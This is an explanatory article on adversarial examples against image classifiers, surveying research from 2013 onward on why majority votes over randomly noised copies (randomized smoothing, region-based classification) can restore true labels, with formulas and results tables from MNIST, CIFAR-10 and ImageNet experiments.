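# Why majority votes over randomly perturbed copies can neutralise adversarial examples

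## What adversarial examples, noisy copies and majority votes are

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier labels it wrongly, while a person would still label it correctly. For example, a few black and white stickers on a road sign can cause a classifier to mislabel it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists similar attacks on classifiers of speech, video, text and malware.

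In 2017 researchers noticed that random noise often undoes the effect of an adversarial example. When they made many noisy copies of one, the classifier often gave most of the copies the true label, so a majority vote recovered it. This vote now has a mathematical guarantee and is called randomized smoothing. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the most promising defences, though it somewhat reduces accuracy.

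### Images as points, labels as regions

To a classifier, a digital image is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats a grey image of h × w pixels as a point with h × w coordinates, each the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image needs three coordinates per pixel. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each digit is a point in 784 dimensions. The small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 have 3,072 coordinates. The photographs of ImageNet, which are sorted into a thousand classes, have 150,528 at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels.

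A classifier f gives every point in this space a label, which divides the space into decision regions, one for each label. The surface between two regions is a decision boundary. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute a score for each label (a logit) and return the label with the highest score. On a decision boundary, two labels tie for the highest score. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) describes an attack as moving the original, unaltered image (the clean input) out of one region and into another.

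### Distortion and the three norms

Let x be a clean input with true label y. A deliberately altered input x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance from x to x′, called the distortion, is below some small limit. The limit is used in place of a human observer's judgement that the true class has not changed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state the underlying assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true class.

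Researchers measure the distance with one of three norms. If a grey image of four pixels changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), the pixel differences are 0, +0.3, −0.4 and 0.

- L0 counts the coordinates that differ. Here it is 2. (For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels, whichever of the three colours changes.)
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
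- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, here 0.4.

The three norms can give very different values for the same change. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1 under every norm, but shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distortion of 784, an L2 distortion of 2.8 and an L∞ distortion of 0.1.

Typical limits are small. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses an L∞ limit of 0.031 for several defences, which lets each pixel value change by about 8 of its 256 brightness levels. An L2 distortion of 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

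None of these norms matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to pick a best one. Cao and Gong point out that a successful attack should make the classifier give a wrong label without changing the label a person would give. Nobody knows how to check the person's label automatically, so published success rates usually count only the classifier's errors, with the size of the distortion reported as a rough substitute for the human check. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms by arguing that a classifier that fails against small-norm changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, though they accept that resisting such changes does not make a classifier safe in the real world.

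### Where an attack aims and where it stops

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as 7 for a handwritten 0. The targeted task is harder, and a method for it also solves the untargeted one. Cao and Gong run a targeted attack once for each wrong label and keep the result with the least distortion. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, including many dog breeds, the untargeted task can be too easy to be a meaningful test. Athalye and colleagues use targeted attacks there because they see little significance in a classifier mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

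For the majority vote it matters more how far past the boundary an attack goes. A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, which leaves the input only just across the decision boundary. A high-confidence attack pushes it well past. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe an algorithm of theirs that does either, depending on one setting. It takes many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly lowers the quantity

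‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. Z_t is the logit of the target label, Z_other is the highest logit among the remaining labels, and c is a weight that the algorithm finds by search. As long as some other label leads, the second term is positive, and lowering it moves the image towards t. With κ = 0 the term stops falling once the target label draws level. From there only the distortion counts, so the search settles at the boundary. With κ = 20 the term goes on falling until the target label leads by 20, and the image ends up deeper in the wrong region. (κ is a margin in logits, so it does not directly give the distance to the boundary.)

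An adversarial example made with κ = 0 sits right at the decision boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that any further slight change may return it to a correct label. Random noise also changes the input, though not always slightly.

Some attacks instead fix the distortion limit in advance and increase the classifier's error as much as the limit allows, with no rule that stops them at the boundary.

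### Noisy copies and the voting classifier

A noisy copy of x is x + ε, where ε is a fresh draw of random noise. The noise is commonly Gaussian or uniform. Gaussian noise adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Uniform noise adds an independent draw from a fixed interval in which all values are equally likely. Cao and Gong use uniform noise with r = 0.3. They call r the length of a hypercube around the image, but in their formula it is half the length, so each pixel value can move by up to 0.3 in either direction as long as it stays between 0 and 1.

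An ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, labels each copy. The voting classifier g returns whichever label f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c )

Cohen and colleagues define g this way for Gaussian noise, and the uniform version has the same form. The noise produces a spread of points around x, and g returns the label whose decision region contains the largest share of them. So g(x) depends on a whole neighbourhood of x, while f(x) depends only on x itself. This might help because, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, a small shift of x can change f(x) arbitrarily but cannot change the distribution of points around x by much.

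Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so they are estimated by drawing n noisy copies and counting the labels. Suppose 100 copies of a digit produce 62 votes for 0, 30 for 6 and 8 for other digits. The vote returns 0. If the digit really is a 0, its true-label share, the fraction of its noisy copies to which f gives the true label, is about 0.62. This estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which falls to about half a point with the 10,000 copies that Cao and Gong draw. The winning label needs only more votes than any other, so 40 out of 100 could be enough, but "majority vote" is the usual name. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the two leading counts are too close to identify the winner reliably.

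The function g is fixed once f and the noise distribution are fixed, but a vote over a limited number of random copies only estimates g, so the result can vary between runs. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* that any randomised classifier may label the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. An attack on such a classifier should therefore be judged by its probability of success on each image, not by a single success or failure.

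### The observation

For an adversarial example x′ of a clean input with true label y, the observation of 2017 is this:

f(x′) ≠ y, and yet f(x′ + ε) = y for more than half of the draws of ε.

The base classifier gets the adversarial example wrong but gets most noisy copies of it right. The true-label share at x′ is therefore above one half, so g(x′) = y. Cao and Gong found this for most, but not all, of the adversarial examples they measured on MNIST. They built those examples with the Carlini and Wagner attacks at κ = 0, so they tested only minimum-distortion examples, not high-confidence ones.

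A classifier usually keeps its label when someone adds moderate noise to a clean input x, so f(x + ε) = y for most draws of ε. This older, less surprising fact is easily confused with the claim that a majority vote over noisy copies of an adversarial example x′ can recover the correct label, but it does not imply that claim. A classifier could label nearly every noisy copy of every clean image correctly and still mislabel every noisy copy of an adversarial example that lay deep enough inside a region where it assigns the wrong label.

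A vote is useful only if noisy copies of clean inputs keep their labels, because otherwise it would ruin the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. Noisy copies of adversarial examples must also lose the wrong label, or the vote would only confirm the attacker's choice. The first condition may not hold. Cohen and colleagues warn that a network trained only on clean images will not necessarily recognise very noisy ones, so they add noise to the training images. Cao and Gong leave the network unchanged and limit the noise instead, raising r only as far as accuracy on clean images allows.

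The noise that restores the true label is more than twice as large as the adversarial change that removed it. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L2 distortion of 2.05 for their adversarial examples against an ordinary MNIST network, while uniform noise with r = 0.3 moves a 784-pixel image by an L2 distance of about 4.8. The smaller change alters the label because the attacker searched for a direction that crosses the boundary, whereas the noise has a random direction.

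### What the attacker may know

Whether the vote counts as a defence depends on what the attacker knows. Sharad and colleagues divide attackers on randomised defences, including Cao and Gong's vote, into three types. A black-box attacker has only public information. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which in their experiments means full knowledge of the base classifier and none of the defence. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of both.

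The terms for how much an attacker knows vary between papers. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner call an attacker "zero-knowledge" if they can read every weight in the base classifier but are unaware of any defence. Similarly, an attack can be white-box against an undefended network but grey-box once a majority vote is added.

A white-box attacker on a voting classifier knows the network's weights, the noise distribution and the number of copies, but not the random draws. Athalye and colleagues adopt this rule, and *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also lets the attacker read the model but not touch the seeds of the random number generator. Carlini and colleagues think it fair to give the defender this advantage, by analogy with cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. Such a secret has to be easy to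 replace and impossible to extract by querying the system, and noise that the defender draws afresh for every input can meet both conditions. A single fixed random vector added to every output would not, since an attacker could find it by subtraction.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard success against attackers who are unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that "in no way suggests" it will hold against others. The white-box test remains the most common in the field because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). By that standard, the 2017 observation is weak evidence of security because its adversarial examples came from attacks on the base classifier alone. Randomized smoothing provides a certified radius, a distance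 within which no change can alter the label g(x), however much the attacker knows.

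## 2013 to 2016: Are adversarial examples isolated points or large regions?

Random noise can restore an adversarial example's true label only if it moves the example out of the region the classifier mislabels. Almost any noise should do this if adversarial examples are isolated points, but the wrong label may persist under a lot of noise if they fill large regions. Between 2013 and 2016 researchers proposed three accounts of these regions, and some of the researchers began to test the regions with noise.

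### Pockets, linear behaviour and tilted boundaries

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their targeted, minimum-distortion attack succeeded on every image they tried with only a tiny change. On MNIST the typical change was about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square). Larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in two of their networks. Even at a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, 51% of them kept the correct label.

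Random sampling around an image rarely turned up an error, so Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets". They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a number picked at random is almost never rational. Every image might likewise have adversarial examples very close to it that random sampling would almost never find. This was only a suggestion, and it fitted poorly with their own finding that many adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training images. That would be surprising if each network had its own scattering of isolated points.

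Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite. They started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of 784 pixels by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, and the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by 0.1 × 784 × m = 78.4m. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of similar size the score typically moves by only about 0.1 × √784 × m = 2.8m. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large effect, but only if their signs are coordinated with those of the weights.

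Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. To test this, they introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. A single step of 0.25 made one MNIST network mislabel 89.4% of the images. They argued that the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that adversarial examples fill broad, contiguous regions. When they moved an image of a 4 steadily along the attack direction, the network mislabelled it over a long unbroken stretch. This test followed only one line through the region, so it didn't show how wide the region is in other directions.

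Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected both accounts. They objected to the pockets account because nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule. They objected to the linear account because a classifier's score for the clean image also grows with the number of pixels, so a larger image gives the attacker no relative advantage. When they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels to check this, the change needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits stayed at about 0.16 per pixel. They also built a simple set of images, each half random noise and half solid black or white, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because any change big enough to flip its label visibly turns the black half white or the white half black.

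Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Training determines where the decision boundary cuts through the sheet, but may leave the angle of the cut almost free. A boundary nearly parallel to the sheet can separate the two classes about as well as a perpendicular one, while lying very close to all the images. They calculated an example in which the variance of the images is a million times smaller across the sheet than along it. Increasing the boundary's tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but cuts their typical distance from the boundary to about a sixth. The region beyond such a boundary can be enormous. However, their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and they call their picture of the general case a severe oversimplification.

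Later evidence weighed against near-linearity as the cause of adversarial examples. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found the exact points where a line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. A clean image and its adversarial example usually lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did. This doesn't settle how large adversarial regions are, because a region can be broad without the network being linear inside it.

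### Testing the regions with noise

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried to remove adversarial changes by adding noise, which they expected to work because they assumed the "blind-spots" were small. On MNIST they added Gaussian noise and averaged the network's predictions over 20 runs, which is close to the majority vote that other researchers proposed three years later. In their convolutional network (a type designed for images), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to the input and the hidden layers, recovered only a little over 35% of the adversarial examples and slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. Blurring the image recovered more than half, but raised the error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%.

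Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots were relatively large, but their attack may have exaggerated their size. They attacked a whole set of images with one setting, strong enough to fool the network 99% of the time, so it probably pushed many images further past the boundary than necessary.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, ran a more systematic test, also with a minimum-distortion attack. They studied three classifiers:

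- a linear classifier on MNIST, with an error rate of about 7.5%
- a convolutional network on MNIST, with an error rate of 0.8%
- OverFeat, a large network that had placed fourth in the 2013 ImageNet competition.

For each classifier they made 125 adversarial images. On MNIST they picked 125 correctly classified digits and gave each a random wrong label as its target. On ImageNet they took five photographs from each of five classes (abaya, ambulance, banana, kit fox and volcano) and attacked each photograph five times, with schooner, bolete mushroom, hook, lemur and safe as the targets.

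They then added Gaussian noise to every adversarial image and to the clean image it came from. The noise variance ranged from 2⁻⁵ to 2⁵ times the variance of the adversarial change across pixels, so the strongest noise had a standard deviation about 5.7 times that of the change. At each noise level, they drew 100 noisy copies per image and recorded whether the classifier gave the original label, the attacker's label or another label.

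Tabacof and Valle had to add noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move the images completely out of the wrong region, especially on ImageNet. Clean images were much more stable under noise than adversarial ones. On MNIST, weak noise returned more adversarial images to their correct label with the linear classifier than with the convolutional network, but strong noise also left more of them with the attacker's label.

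These are averages, and individual images varied a lot. For almost every ImageNet image, either all the noisy copies kept their label or all of them switched. On MNIST, the share of copies that switched was spread much more smoothly across images. Tabacof and Valle also tried noise with the same distribution of pixel values as the adversarial changes, which had more extreme values than Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, this noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise of the same variance, for both adversarial and clean images. On MNIST, the choice of noise made little difference.

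This rules out the literal version of the pocket account for many of the images. If their adversarial examples were isolated points, even the weakest noise would have removed the wrong label. For other images, every noisy copy switched labels, so not all the regions are broad. Tabacof and Valle conclude that adversarial images are "not necessarily isolated" and that many lie in relatively dense regions.

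### Why random noise rarely harms a clean input

If large regions of wrong labels lie so close to clean images, it seems hard to explain why random noise does not push the images into them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) gave a precise explanation for flat boundaries in *Robustness of classifiers*.

Take an input x with d coordinates, at a distance ρ from a flat decision boundary. Let u be the direction that leads straight to the boundary, and v the direction in which x actually moves, both vectors of length 1. A step of length t along v brings x closer to the boundary by t(v·u), so x reaches the boundary when

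t = ρ / (v·u)

An attacker chooses v = u, which makes v·u = 1 and t = ρ. Now suppose chance picks v. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. We can turn the axes so that u is one of them, which means that (v·u)² also averages 1/d. The typical size of v·u is then 1/√d, and

t ≈ √d · ρ

The value of √d is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10, and about 388 for ImageNet at the usual image size. Random noise typically has to be that many times longer than the smallest adversarial change to reach the same boundary, because almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. (Fawzi and colleagues also allow steps backwards along v, so every direction counts in their measure.)

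The same calculation changes the interpretation of Tabacof and Valle's ImageNet results. OverFeat's images have 146,523 coordinates, so √d is about 383. Random noise as long as the adversarial change moves an image towards or away from a flat boundary by only about 1/383 of that length. If the attack overshot the boundary by 1% of its own length, almost every noisy copy would keep the wrong label. So an image may have been close to the boundary even if all its noisy copies kept the wrong label.

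Images whose noisy copies all switched are harder to explain. An adversarial example lies on the wrong side of the boundary. If that boundary is flat and no other is near, at least half of the copies stay on the wrong side, however strong the noise. If none do, the wrong region must be narrow or bend away from the image, or other boundaries must be close by.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered partly random noise, where m independent directions are chosen at random and the attacker finds the smallest combination of them that crosses the boundary. For a flat boundary, the required length falls from about √d · ρ for fully random noise to about √(d/m) · ρ. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the smallest possible one. In a related experiment, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the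 distance to the boundary along random directions within small sets of adversarial ones. This distance grew with the number of dimensions, though less than proportionally. A flat boundary would give the same pattern, since a random direction points less directly at the boundary when there are more dimensions.

### How flat the boundary has to be

Real decision boundaries are curved, and a random step travels a long way before it reaches one. A surface that curves like a sphere of radius R departs from a flat plane by about s²/(2R) over a sideways distance s. Here s is about √d · ρ, so the departure is about dρ²/(2R), which is small compared with ρ only if R is much larger than dρ/2.

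The formal condition of Fawzi and colleagues has the same shape. They define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply curved point. For a single random direction they require

κρ ≤ 0.2 / (ζd)

where ζ is at least 1 and depends on how certain the result should be. On CIFAR-10 this means that R must be more than 15,000 times ρ. The condition applies to the boundary between two labels at a time, so the sharp corners where three regions meet do not violate it.

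Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, two for small images and two for ImageNet, averaging over 1,000 images for each. When attacks were confined to random sets of directions, their average length was within 10% of √(d/m) times that of the shortest unrestricted attack. But the smallest sets had m = d/100, which is still about 1,500 directions on ImageNet. The tests therefore support the formula for partly random noise but do not cover a single random direction. The curvature κ was too difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except at corners. Later researchers measured the curvature directly and found that it matters in some directions.

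Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested fully random noise, in work they revised in 2024. They first proved a limit for flat boundaries. Let ε now stand for the distance from a clean input to the boundary, δ for the maximum length of the noise, and n for the number of coordinates. If chance picks a point anywhere in the ball of radius δ around the input, the probability that it falls beyond the boundary is at most

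½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap that fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(δ² − ε²). The volume of a ball in n dimensions grows with the nth power of its radius, so when n is in the thousands, even a slightly smaller radius means a vastly smaller volume.

This removes much of the conflict between pockets and large regions. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) still argues that adversarial examples must occupy a very small volume, since otherwise a few random draws would find one. That is correct for the neighbourhood of a clean image. But the region beyond a flat boundary is unbounded and still takes up only a minute fraction of that neighbourhood, so random draws can miss a region even when it is large.

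Sutton and colleagues then compared attacks with random noise on real networks. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and German road signs, they trained separate networks to tell two classes apart. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, with all thousand classes. They attacked each image along a single gradient direction and recorded the smallest change that worked. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each clean image that they could attack, with sizes up to a fixed multiple of the attack's length. The last three columns give the share of attackable images that the network mislabelled after at least one of the 2,000 changes.

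| Test images | Could be attacked | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German road signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The figures in the first three rows are medians over several two-class networks, and the results for individual networks varied widely. At ten times the attack's length, the figures for the nine CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 6.4% to 45.1%.

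An image counts towards the 40.57% if even one of 2,000 random changes fools the network, so the figure does not mean that random changes usually fool it. Sutton and colleagues give two example images for a network that separates cats from aeroplanes. When the random changes were ten times as long as the attack, 4.15% of them fooled the network on the cat and 0.2% on the aeroplane. A majority vote would have labelled both images correctly by a wide margin.

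Even so, 40.57% is far more than a flat boundary allows. For n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, the limit is

½ × (1 − 0.01)^1536 ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million per draw. With 2,000 draws per image, at most about 1 image in 5,000 should have produced an error, but about 2 in 5 did. The boundaries of these networks cannot be flat planes at the measured distance.

The attack searched only one direction, however, so its length is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about two-thirds of that length, a flat boundary could produce roughly the observed number of errors. But if the network were linear all the way to the boundary, the gradient would point straight at the nearest part of it, and the attack would have found the true distance. So either the boundary bends or the gradient points away from its nearest part, and the simple flat picture fails in both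 cases. That picture is still useful for explaining why noise twice as long as the attack does so little, but it is a poor guide to the effect of noise ten times as long.

Sutton and colleagues warn that a classifier's resistance to random noise does not show that it will resist an attack. On more than 99% of the CIFAR-10 images that could be attacked successfully, their networks withstood every random change of up to twice the attack's length. Training with noise did not reliably help either. In their experiments, it left most images open to attack, and large noise reduced accuracy. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with random noise left the error rate under their attack at 86% to 90%, compared with 89.4% without it, while training on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%.

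Sutton and colleagues go further and state that adding random noise to an attacked image is very unlikely to restore the correct label. This follows from their theory if the image lies well beyond a flat boundary, but their experiments added noise only to clean images. If an attacked image stopped exactly at a flat boundary, half of its noisy copies would get the true label, and fewer would if it went past the boundary. A single flat boundary therefore can't produce the shares above one half that Cao and Gong measured in 2017.

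## 2017: A majority vote over noisy copies recovers the true label

Cao and Gong presented their measurement at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference in 2017. They trained a network on MNIST, using the same design as Carlini and Wagner, and picked one test image of a 0 at random. They attacked the image with all three versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which keep the distortion small in L0, L2 and L∞ respectively. Each version made one adversarial example for each of the nine wrong digits, 27 in total.

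Cao and Gong centred a hypercube with half-width r = 0.3 on the clean 0 and on each adversarial example, drew 10,000 points uniformly from each hypercube, and had the network label them. The network labelled almost all the points around the clean image as 0. It also labelled a majority of the points around most of the adversarial examples as 0, even though it labelled the adversarial examples themselves as other digits.

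This evidence is narrow because all 27 examples come from one image, one network and one family of minimum-distortion attacks. A digit that is easier to confuse with others, such as a 4 or a 9, might have behaved differently. Tests of the defence that Cao and Gong built on this observation provide broader support.

### Region-based classification

Their defence, region-based classification, is a voting classifier with uniform noise. It draws 1,000 points from the hypercube around each input, without checking whether the input is adversarial, and returns the label the base classifier gives them most often.

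The base classifier needs no retraining, so the method also works with networks that are already in use. However, the classifier must run 1,000 times per input instead of once.

r is difficult to choose. If it is too small, the hypercube around an adversarial example doesn't reach the region of the true label, and if it is too large, the hypercube around a clean input spreads into wrong regions. Cao and Gong tuned r on 5,000 clean images held back from training, because a defender may never see the adversarial examples an attacker will use. Starting from r = 0, they raised r in steps of 0.01 as long as the vote was at least as accurate on these images as the base classifier alone, and kept the last value that passed. They wanted the largest such value so that an attacker would have to push an image further past the boundary to win the vote.

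On MNIST this gave r = 0.3, and smaller values raised the accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10 it gave only r = 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness levels. On 10,000 separate test images, the vote matched the base classifier's accuracy on both datasets, at 99.4% for MNIST and 90.1% for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training and distillation, two rival defences that retrain the network, lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 88.1% and 88.3%.

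This rule protects accuracy on clean images but does not ensure that the chosen noise is strong enough to restore the label of an adversarial example. The value of r is also specific to each network. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, borrowed r = 0.02 for a different CIFAR-10 network, and the vote labelled 93 of 100 clean images correctly, compared with 96 for the network alone. Stronger noise can lower accuracy far more. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added noise to the input and inside a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Its accuracy on clean images fell to about 20%, even though they combined the results of many noisy runs.

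### Which attacks the vote stopped

Cao and Gong tested the vote on 100 images from each dataset, all of which the base classifier labelled correctly. They made every adversarial example against the base classifier. The attacks they used follow gradients, and a vote count has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps.

They used four attacks besides the three by Carlini and Wagner. DeepFool treats the network as linear at each step and moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method changes the input in one step, and its iterative version takes several smaller steps. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a limited number of pixels, often by a lot.

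Each attack except DeepFool, which is untargeted, produced nine adversarial examples per image, one for each wrong label. A targeted attack succeeded if the vote returned the attacker's label. The untargeted version succeeded on an image if the vote returned a wrong label for at least one of its nine examples. The table gives the success rates against the vote.

| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
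|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 19.1% | 95% | 6.3% | 41% |
| DeepFool | – | 34% | – | 20% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |
| Fast gradient sign | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| JSMA | 53% | 98% | 78% | 100% |

Nearly all these rates were 100% against the base classifier alone. The targeted fast gradient sign method was the exception, at 38% on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10.

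The vote cut the success rate of the targeted L2 attack from 100% to 0.2% and 2.6%, but it was much less effective against cruder attacks. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted fast gradient sign method fooled the vote on every image with an average change of 0.0079 per pixel, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. This attack dates from 2014 and is not adapted to the vote.

Cao and Gong suggest that cruder attacks beat the vote more often because they make larger changes, which push the image further past the boundary. The MNIST results fit this, as JSMA changed 72 pixels on average and beat the vote far more often than the L0 attack, which changed only 19. But the size of the change explains only part of the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the targeted iterative attack succeeded about ten times as often as the targeted L∞ attack, although their average distortions were almost the same (0.008 and 0.007).

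Within a single attack, the examples that beat the vote can even be less distorted than average. On MNIST, the few targeted L2 examples that beat it had an average distortion of 0.91, compared with 2.01 for all the examples. They probably came from clean images that already lay close to a boundary, where even a small change leaves few noisy copies with the true label.

### Failed attacks and restored labels

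The targeted success rates overstate how well the vote worked. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 0 so that the classifier labels it 6, and the classifier then labels most of the noisy copies 8. The attack counts as a failure because the vote did not return 6, but the label is still wrong. A targeted success rate of 0.2% therefore doesn't mean that the vote restored the true label in the other 99.8% of cases.

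On MNIST, the vote sometimes returned a digit that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target. Of the 900 targeted L2 examples, 0.2% succeeded, which is about 2 examples from at most 2 images. The untargeted attack succeeded on 19 of the 100 images, so the vote must have returned such a third label on at least 17 of them.

For this reason, the untargeted figures are a fairer test of a defence. Liu and colleagues also use untargeted attacks in their experiments, arguing that they are strictly harder to defend against.

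The untargeted figures are also strict, because an image counts as a failure if even one of its nine examples is mislabelled. If 19 images had at least one mislabelled example, then between 19 and 171 of the 900 examples were mislabelled, so the vote restored the true label for between 81% and 98% of the L2 examples on MNIST. For the L0 attack, the same reasoning gives a range of 5% to 81%, which is too wide to be very useful.

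He and colleagues measured how often the vote recovered the true label, using an untargeted attack, 100 noisy copies per vote and 100 test images from each dataset. Against the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack at κ = 0, the vote was correct for 95% of the MNIST images and 71% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0% for the base classifier. This confirms the 2017 observation on many more images and on other networks, though the CIFAR-10 result is clearly lower than Cao and Gong's.

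The vote hardly helped against the fast gradient sign method, with changes of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 9% to 16% on MNIST and fell from 17% to 16% on CIFAR-10.

He and colleagues also found that the vote could reduce accuracy on adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained MNIST network labelled 94% of the fast gradient sign images correctly by itself, but only 54% with the vote. They found that adversarial training had shortened the distance from clean MNIST images to the decision boundaries in random directions, which makes the network more sensitive to noise.

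### The noise is longer than the adversarial change

The length of the noise in Cao and Gong's vote follows from r. Each coordinate of the noise is uniform between −r and r, so its square averages r²/3. Over n coordinates the squares add up to about nr²/3, which gives a typical length of

r · √(n/3)

With hundreds or thousands of coordinates, almost every draw has a length close to this value. For the targeted L2 attack, the comparison is as follows:

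| | n | r | Length of the noise | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 4.85 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The noise is about 2.4 times as long as the adversarial change on MNIST and 3.3 times as long on CIFAR-10, which fits the earlier results of Tabacof and Valle.

The noise is longer than the adversarial change, but its direction is random, so it typically moves an MNIST image by only 4.85/28, or about 0.17, along the direction of the attack. This is less than a tenth of the distance the attacker moved it. The noisy copies therefore keep nearly all of the adversarial change, but a minimum-distortion attack leaves the image just across the decision boundary, so they need to move only a short way to cross back.

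On MNIST, part of the noise is the same in every copy, because the hypercube stops at the limits of the brightness scale. A black pixel (value 0) can only become lighter, by 0.15 on average, and a fully white one can only become darker. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so all the noisy copies lose contrast. If every pixel were fully black or white, this shared change would have a length of 0.15 × 28 = 4.2, while the part that differs from copy to copy would have a length of only about 2.4. Some of the recovery on MNIST may therefore come from the lower contrast rather than the randomness. CIFAR-10 is a better test of the randomness, because a change of 0.02 seldom reaches the limits.

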